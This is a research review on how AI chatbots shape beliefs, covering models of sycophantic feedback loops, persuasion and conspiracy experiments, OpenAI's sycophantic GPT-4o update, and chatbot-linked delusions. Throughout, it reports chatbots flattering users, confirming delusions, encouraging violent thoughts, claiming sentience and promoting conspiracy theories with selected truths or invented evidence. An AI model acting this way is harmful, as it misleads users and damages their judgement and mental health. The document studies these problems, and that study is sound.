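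Warning the user also helps, but it doesn't fully prevent spiralling either. A user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic can estimate how often it flatters her and discount what it says. This works best against extreme flattery, which is easy to notice. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, even warned users spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Warned users did worse with a sycophantic chatbot that said only true things than with one that made things up, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

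This chatbot has no goal of convincing the user of anything in particular. Chandra and colleagues attribute sycophancy in real chatbots to training on users' ratings. Whether a flattering system is technically aligned depends on what its developer wanted, but the mathematics is the same either way.

The result relies on the chatbot being the user's only source of evidence. If she also talked to a doctor whose answers didn't depend on her opinions, the doctor's evidence would gradually favour the truth. Chandra and colleagues recommend reducing sycophancy itself, because preventing false statements and warning users aren't enough.

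In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) reach a similar result with a different model. Their chatbot invents examples that fit whatever hypothesis the user proposes. On average, users' beliefs get no closer to the truth, but each user becomes more confident. When 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with an AI's help, 29.5% of those who saw random examples succeeded, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT model.

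The feedback between user and chatbot also seems to occur outside the laboratory. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) finds that models in which chatbot and user influence each other fit the chat logs of people with delusions much better than models in which the influence runs only one way. This sample can't show how common such spirals are. The experimental evidence is mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) presents results that, according to its authors, should "assuage" worries about sycophantic AI as a source of confirming feedback.

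In the model by Chandra and colleagues, users who start with the same beliefs can become certain of opposite things. This looks like the beginning of an epistemic collapse, but each user in the model talks only to a chatbot. There are no courts or newspapers that could settle the matter, and no friends who could tell a user she was wrong.

### When echoes count as evidence

Other models follow whole populations, where the danger is that everyone comes to agree on something false. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models one AI and many users, all trying to estimate the same quantity, such as the effect of a diet on blood pressure. Every day each user makes their own rough measurement and consults the AI, which has learned from what all the users believed the day before. Users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their earlier opinions. The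 AI also treats their opinions as independent of what it told them.

Let *N* be the number of participants including the AI, *λ*₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group fails to learn the truth if

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

The left-hand side measures how strongly an opinion returns to users after passing through the AI. If it is below 1, these echoes fade and beliefs come to follow the new measurements. If it is above 1, confidence based on echoes grows exponentially, while new measurements add the same small amount every day. Errors in the early measurements then permanently determine what everyone believes. In simulations, the group approached the truth at a value of 0.9, but every run at 1.1 settled on a false answer.

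Each user's own measurements, averaged over time, converge on the truth, but users give those measurements less and less weight as the echoes grow stronger.

Qiu and colleagues call the threshold a fairly weak condition because, with a hundred users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross it. They add in a footnote that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, which can make the threshold much harder to cross. If the AI simply averaged the views of a hundred users, each user would have a weight of 1/100, and the left-hand side would equal *λ*₂. The group would then go wrong only if users trusted the AI more than their own evidence. That is far from certain, but it could happen in medicine or law, where people can measure little for themselves.

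This AI is technically aligned too, since it honestly passes on what it has learned. The result depends on both sides counting the same evidence twice. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fact-checking by users, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, would pull the group back towards the truth, though they leave open whether this would be enough. They also want developers to monitor the diversity of users' beliefs and to stop treating human feedback as something AI can't influence. If this kind of lock-in happened, it would be more a permanent error than a breakdown of shared trust, because everybody would trust the same AI.

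*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which speed itself does harm. Each person starts with one rough piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages the views of the people they listen to with the output of an AI, which developers keep retraining on everyone's current views. Everyone eventually agrees, and the closer their consensus is to the average of all the original evidence, the better the outcome.

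Suppose a population is split into a majority and a minority, and each group talks mostly within itself. The majority's views already have too much influence because its members keep repeating them to one another. An AI that updates quickly learns these views and feeds them back before the minority's evidence has spread. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too fast, essentially no way of weighting its training data reliably improves on having no AI across a range of plausible societies. Some weightings do if it updates slowly enough. They also find that several AI systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improve learning even when they update quickly. Replacing them with a single general system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

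Here too the AI is technically aligned, since it only reports a blend of what people think. But nobody in the model learns anything new after the first day, so repeating people's beliefs back to them does more harm than it would in a society that kept making discoveries.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) models when a whole population stops checking AI answers. In its simulations, people who learn from one another's experiences with an AI tend to reach agreement, but this alone doesn't cause overreliance. Overreliance spreads in a cascade when people see others accept unchecked answers and come to think of that as normal. Well-designed feedback about whether the answers were right prevents the collapse, much as it did for the people who talked to an AI that was always wrong.

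### Where an intelligence explosion would fit

The models by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar; Chandra and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues; and Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues do not include an intelligence explosion. Nobody in them uses AI to build better AI or has to deal with a flood of discoveries. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models an explosion in which AI improvements arrive at random times. It covers when the explosion would come, how early an observer could distinguish it from steady exponential growth, and a race with oversight, but not what the public believes.

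The equation for knowledge collapse can represent faster change through a larger *Σ*². General knowledge can never exceed 1/*Σ*², however hard people study, because part of what they learn is out of date by the next period. If the world changed ten times as fast, *Σ*² would be ten times as large and the limit would fall to a tenth of its original value. AI that made general discoveries could bring knowledge closer to the limit but couldn't raise it. However, the fall in the limit assumes that each period lasts as long as before. If people also shared and absorbed findings ten times as fast, each period would be a tenth as long and the limit would return to its original value.

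## Experiments on persuasion, correction and flattery

The models in the previous section use assumed values for how much people trust an AI and how far its answers change their views. Experiments can measure both. Researchers randomly assign people to different conversations, ask them all the same questions afterwards, and compare the groups' answers. The persuasion experiments below use scales from 0 to 100, so a shift of ten points is a tenth of the distance from complete disagreement to complete agreement.

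The reason an AI misleads people also matters. The AI may be obeying someone who wants them misled, which is misuse of a technically aligned system. Its training may have had a side effect that the developer didn't want, which is arguably technical misalignment. Or people may like being agreed with, and the developer may be giving them what they like.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults talked about a political issue, for nine minutes on average, with one of 19 language models assigned to argue one side. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people 8.3 points towards their side, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Models told to concentrate on facts and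 evidence moved people 10.6 points.

Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average, surprisingly little given common worries about personalised propaganda. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently in the final stages.

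Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore do little to keep persuasive AI away from propagandists.

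The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to rely on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

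The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. The models may have made false claims because they ran out of true ones when they had to produce two dozen in a few minutes.

The models in these experiments persuaded people because they were told to. Their false claims are harder to classify. The researchers had asked for high-quality facts, and OpenAI presumably didn't intend the newer GPT-4o to make more false claims than the older one. The false claims could be a side effect of training, and so a form of misalignment, or the model could have tried to give true facts and failed, which Christiano's definition of alignment would count as incompetence. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

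### AI against champion debaters

A ten-point shift means little unless we know what a skilled person could do in the same time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The preprint appeared in June, and a November revision added a long follow-up. Most conversations were about one of ten British policy questions and lasted about 14 minutes. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

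| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters chose the policy questions, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

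The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

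This is some of the best evidence that people can't check claims fast enough. It also makes that premise easier to explain, since an AI wouldn't need to find irresistible arguments or secret weaknesses in the mind. Limiting chatbots to fifty words every ninety seconds would be crude and unpopular, but in these conversations it would have made the AI only about as persuasive as a very good debater.

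The advantage extended to charitable donations, at least small ones. In a separate experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A single conversation with an AI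 can therefore still have a small effect on people's opinions many months later.

Here too, the AI did what the researchers asked. Perfect technical alignment would make such a tool more dependable for charities and propagandists alike. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that developers could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, because developers decide which positions their models will argue.

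### Correcting conspiracy theories and spreading them

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. This was encouraging because many people had assumed that believers in conspiracy theories don't respond to evidence. It also supported MacAskill and Moorhouse's hope that AI could check arguments more patiently than a person can. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) covers theories about events still in progress, which are closer to what people would face in an intelligence explosion.

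The same technique can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, a 22% fall, close to the 2024 result. Arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points, and the difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

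The ordinary version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, got almost the same results. The researchers then told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its success against conspiracy theories barely changed, but its success in promoting them fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead.

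The remaining 4.6 points are troubling because the AI achieved them mostly with true statements. It picked suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them, so a fact-checker going sentence by sentence would have found little to correct. The sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model misled its user in much the same way.

In the last experiment, newer models had explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince. So a developer can largely prevent this kind of misuse in its own products. GPT-5.2 didn't follow the researchers' instructions, but it presumably behaved as OpenAI intended, so it was aligned with its developer rather than its user.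 But other developers' models remain available, and the first experiment shows that retraining can remove safeguards.

Some of the results favour the truth. Arguing against a theory was more likely than arguing for it to change someone's mind completely. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when the AI argued for the theory. The last experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After an AI argued for it, that share rose by at most 9 points, and the increases could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, but these were mock posts that no one was asked to publish.

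Corrections also worked very well. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell to about six points below where it had started. But this happened within minutes, and someone who hears a false story from a chatbot in ordinary life may never be corrected or told that it misled them. Costello and colleagues didn't measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted without a correction, because it would have been wrong to leave people with them.

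### Whether people prefer the AI that flatters them

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to favour honest models because they assume users prefer them. Norman doubts this, and several experiments from 2026 bear on who is right.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested 11 widely used models. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 online forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

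Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those with the endorsing AI were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. They nonetheless rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

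This seems to count against MacAskill and Moorhouse, but the experiments had no neutral AI for comparison. People might have liked the first AI for its flattery or disliked the other for scolding them.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral AI. In their most direct test of preference, 500 people had short conversations about a personal problem with a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, without being told which was which. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering AI. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

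The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups had twelve conversations with their assigned AI, and another group had none. Compared with the neutral AI, the flattering one made people slightly less satisfied with their social lives and more inclined to take personal problems to an AI. It didn't make them measurably more certain of their views or less humble about them. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, the flattering AI didn't make them blame the other person in a quarrel any more than the neutral AI did. Some of the harm to judgement that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore reflect a disapproving AI improving judgement rather than a flattering one damaging it. The two research teams share some members, including Cheng and Lee, so this is not an independent replication.

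In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each of about 400 people one of four versions of the same model. One had no special instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy above agreement, and two were instructed to be agreeable to different degrees. Half the participants discussed policies such as a four-day working week, and half got feedback on emails they had written. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the one without special instructions. But they didn't rate either agreeable version above the one without special instructions, and no version changed opinions significantly more often than another.

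The version without instructions was already somewhat sycophantic. On a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly pushed it towards a wrong answer, it answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the accuracy-first version. A company that looked only at its ratings would have no reason to make this model more sycophantic, and good reason not to make it franker.

Norman seems to be right about advice and opinions, but in all three sets of experiments people had no way of discovering that the franker AI was right. They could not check whether they were to blame in a quarrel, and they never saw the results of the accuracy test. When people did see the correct answers, in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, they learned to follow the accurate AI, so markets may still favour honesty where people can discover mistakes.

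The experimental setting also differed from a real market, because participants were paid to talk to the AI and most never compared it with a rival. Users can tire of flattery once they notice it, as OpenAI found when it withdrew an overly sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025. Cheng and colleagues still doubt that market forces will solve the problem, and want regulators to require sycophancy tests before a model is released.

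In the experiments with live conversations, the researchers told the models to flatter, so the results don't show where sycophancy comes from. The usual explanation is that developers train models on people's ratings, and people reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds this only partly true. In three collections of ratings, people preferred somewhat more validating answers on average, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Training on ratings seems to produce flattery on some subjects but not others.

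Flattery that comes from ratings is a training side effect if the developer didn't want it. If the developer finds that it makes customers return more often and leaves it in, the cause is human preference. The same model could therefore move from the first category to the second if its developer read the test results and decided not to change it.

### Why the effects may stay small outside the laboratory

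Sceptics about AI persuasion include the media researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay and the philosopher Dan Williams. Between them, they argue that its effects will stay limited outside the laboratory and that chatbots may make the public better informed. The persuasion researchers' papers contain much of the evidence for this view.

The experiments paid participants for their attention. Few voters would choose to spend fourteen minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot about social care, and those who did would probably already be unusually interested in politics. If the chatbot moved people by 13 points but only one voter in a hundred talked to it, the average voter would move by 0.13 points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. Mass persuasion therefore depends mainly on reaching people,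 and an AI can argue very well and still be no better at reaching them.

Earlier technologies also give reason for doubt. Campaigns spend heavily on political advertising, but Coppock, Hill and Vavreck analysed 59 randomised experiments on it and found small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience. The reasons include people's existing loyalties and limited attention, which AI doesn't obviously change. Any effect also fades, as the follow-up showed, and in a real campaign both sides would have chatbots.

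Chatbots could improve public knowledge because they persuade mostly by supplying information, and most of that information is accurate even when the AI is told to persuade. A person who hears thirty claims from a chatbot, of which 81% are true, may be better informed than one who hears three slogans from a canvasser. Chatbots should be compared with what people would otherwise have heard, and much human campaigning is selective or misleading. People also ask chatbots questions when nobody is trying to persuade them. Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2026 that conversations with AI increase political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

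On this view, the experiments in which an AI promotes conspiracy theories involve an unusual situation, because someone had to tell the model to deceive, and developers can train models to refuse. If most people use assistants whose developers want them to be accurate, the everyday effect of AI would look more like the 2024 experiment, repeated millions of times.

This is a strong case against expecting campaign chatbots to overturn a society's beliefs, but a weaker one against a danger from the assistants people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. If a developer, or a government with power over the developer, gave an assistant a slant, it wouldn't have to win people's attention, because they would already be coming to it for help. Experiments also haven't found that telling people a message comes from an AI makes it less persuasive.

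The effects of repeated conversations could also accumulate. Suppose each conversation moves someone 13 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. With one conversation a month, the shift would eventually cycle between about 9 points just before each conversation and about 22 just after. This probably overstates the effect, because it assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, and people who already agree have less room to move. But it shows why it is only moderately reassuring that the effect of a single conversation fades quickly. Researchers have yet to test whether repeated persuasion builds up in this way.

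The sceptics' argument also depends on developers continuing to want accuracy and on their customers letting them provide it. The preference for flattery makes both less certain.

### One opinion at a time

Norman fears that people's whole picture of the world could break down at once. The persuasion experiments changed one opinion at a time. A participant who changed her mind about a policy still had the same newspaper, friends and idea of what counts as evidence. If the new opinion didn't fit with these, they could lead her to return to her old one, which may be one reason the effects faded. When many beliefs change together, there may be less to reverse the changes. Nobody knows whether people would then change their opinions more easily or cling to the ones they had.

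A little evidence suggests that a change in one belief can spread to others. In the conspiracy experiments, an AI that promoted one theory also raised belief in others that the conversation hadn't mentioned, and an AI that argued against one lowered belief in others. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and a shift across related conspiracy theories is much narrower than a change in worldview.

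Experiments that measure a conversation's effect by comparing two groups from the same society can miss changes that affect both groups. If trust in all experts were falling throughout the country, it would fall in both groups, and the comparison would cancel it out. Experiments on scattered individuals also can't measure what happens when everyone's friends have talked to an AI. Researchers could get closer by giving whole towns or schools different assistants for several years and tracking many beliefs together, though it would be unethical to try to make a town's shared knowledge collapse.

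The topics were also familiar. When an AI claimed that aircraft spray chemicals to control people's behaviour, the researchers could check the claim against reliable online sources and draw on those sources in their corrections. In an intelligence explosion, many important claims would be too new for any settled source to exist.

The main limitation of these experiments is that they rarely made people choose between conflicting authorities. The conspiracy experiments came closest, because participants had one conversation in which an AI made a case and a second in which an AI refuted it. But the researchers told participants that the first conversation had misled them, so they knew which to believe. Two parties arguing about a malaria-fighting mosquito would have two fluent AIs contradicting each other and no researcher to say which was wrong.

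## What has been observed in deployed AI systems

Researchers study deployed AI systems using what companies publish about their users, samples of conversations, hospital records and public posts. This evidence covers far more people than an experiment can, and it reflects real decisions. But nobody assigns some users a flattering chatbot and others an honest one, as an experiment would, so there is rarely a comparison group. The rates are also easy to misread without knowing who or what the researchers counted.

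As with the experiments, what each finding says about misalignment depends on whether the system did what its developer wanted.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

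OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked like an improvement, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

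OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop it from releasing a sycophantic model. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI said the update departed from its intentions, since its model spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. The episode was therefore a case of technical misalignment, though there is no sign that the model had a hidden aim. But the pressure toward sycophancy came partly from users' approval, as in the laboratory experiments on flattery, so the episode is also evidence of a commercial pressure that would remain even if developers could build exactly what they wanted.

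OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but its flattery was blatant. A milder slant that users liked could have lasted much longer.

### Delusions among chatbot users

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that about 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, this meant about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment.

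OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives, which matter a lot when the symptoms are this rare. Suppose that two users in every 10,000 have symptoms of psychosis or mania, and the system finds both but wrongly flags five others. It would report a rate of 0.07%, but five of every seven users it flagged would not have the symptoms.

The estimate also includes people whose symptoms have nothing to do with ChatGPT, such as those who use it during a psychotic episode that began for other reasons. To find out whether ChatGPT makes such episodes worse, researchers would need to compare these users with similar people who don't use it, and OpenAI's figures don't include that comparison.

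The model's replies are better evidence of whether it did what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. Its automated graders scored the previous version of GPT-5 as behaving as desired 27% of the time, and the updated version 92%. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the older model's 73% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. OpenAI had also just made its model spec more explicit about not affirming ungrounded beliefs that might be linked to distress, so some of the failures may have gone against an intention it had only recently spelled out.

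Hospital records provide a count that doesn't depend on an AI company. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They read the notes that mentioned AI in the records of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They found 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total, whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 cases and to bring on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, which suggests that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness.

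Bergson and colleagues say that their figure converges with OpenAI's figures, but they measure different things. Theirs is a share of patients over more than three years and counts only cases where a clinician wrote about the chatbot, while OpenAI's are shares of weekly users and messages. They also note that doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. But chatbots also had many more users by then, and doctors may have been more inclined to ask about them.

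Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. PsyPost reports that delusions had worsened in eleven of them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks doctors' notes miss many more cases. Some patients also used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

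Surveys produce much higher figures. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 about experiences such as using AI to reinforce paranoid or grandiose beliefs. Among AI users whose answers to a screening questionnaire suggested a raised risk of psychosis, between 13.3% and 30.7% reported each experience. These users were also about twice as likely as others to use chatbots several times a day. But a high score on the questionnaire isn't a diagnosis, and a single survey can't show whether heavy use led to the symptoms or the reverse.

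The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Because all the logs came from people who reported harm, they can't show how common such conversations are or whether chatbots flatter other users less.

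*AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a 2025 commentary, points out that patients have long believed that radio, television or websites were sending them personal messages. On this view, chatbots are a new subject for old delusions. Unlike a television, though, a chatbot responds to what the patient says. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

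If they do, it could still be unclear whether the chatbot was misaligned. A chatbot that agrees with a frightened man that his family is spying on him may have learned to seek approval, or it may have failed to recognise the delusion.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, without selecting for people who had already come to harm. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and Claude models did most of the reading to protect users' privacy. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for several kinds of risk. The stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

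One of the risks was "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. It counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). In 0.048% (about one in 2,100), there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Some thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because users may never tell Claude what they did next. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily at the 0.076% rate.

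Claude misled people mostly by enthusiastically confirming suspicions they brought to it, and seldom by inventing facts. Users then built larger theories on the confirmation. This resembles the feedback in Chandra and colleagues' model, except that real users could also talk to friends and doctors.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and so did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, probably because many of them regretted it. The high ratings for conversations that left users with false beliefs support Norman's doubts about the market. Still, people who rate conversations may not be typical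 users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker reply.

In the same data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. New Claude models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

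When Claude validated a persecution story, it presumably departed from what Anthropic wanted. But training didn't strongly discourage such behaviour. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into unhealthy replies, choosing the reply this model scored highest didn't make unhealthy replies much more or less common.

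Other conversations are better evidence of a separate problem. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic partner and sent the messages unchanged. Claude did what they asked, but a few later said the words hadn't felt like their own. The study left out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so its rates don't cover people who used Claude to deceive others.

### Asking chatbots to check the facts

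People also use chatbots to check what they read. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests on X between February and September 2025, sent either to Grok, the chatbot built into X, or to Perplexity, a rival. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time on a sample of 188 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with one another about as often, 59.3% of the time.

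Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. This is a mild version of the mosquito case, in which each party's supporters consult their own AI. So far, the two AIs mostly give the same answers. When Wack and Warren asked Perplexity to judge posts that Grok had already judged, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts on which Perplexity couldn't reach a conclusion. However, neither AI was working for a party, and both could make the same mistakes.

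Wack and Warren also collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true. If Grok was usually right, people doubted true posts about as often as false ones. Community Notes can do little for the true posts, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts that users had questioned, but X could not display any of them. The lack of visible confirmation could matter much more in an intelligence explosion, when many startling claims would be true and people would need a reason to believe them.

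A request for a fact-check doesn't show that the user wanted or believed the answer. Wack and Warren used an AI to classify the requests, and it labeled about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. *Asking Grok* (2026), an analysis of 169,137 exchanges, describes the chatbot as widely adopted but "shallowly used".

Grok has also failed when events were moving fast. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes incorrect fact-checks from the first days of the war in June 2025, when an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views. Performance on breaking news is probably a better guide to how AI systems would check facts during an intelligence explosion than performance on claims that reporters have had months to investigate.

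X now also lets AI systems write Community Notes, while human contributors' ratings decide which notes appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers make the system faster and increase the number of notes rated helpful. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) field-tested one such writer and found that 13% of its notes were rated "helpful" and 1% "not helpful", compared with 18% and 4% of notes by people. The AI still had a higher rate of helpful notes than 85% of individual human writers, presumably because the best writers produce many of the human notes. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI, which submitted its notes later and so received fewer ratings.

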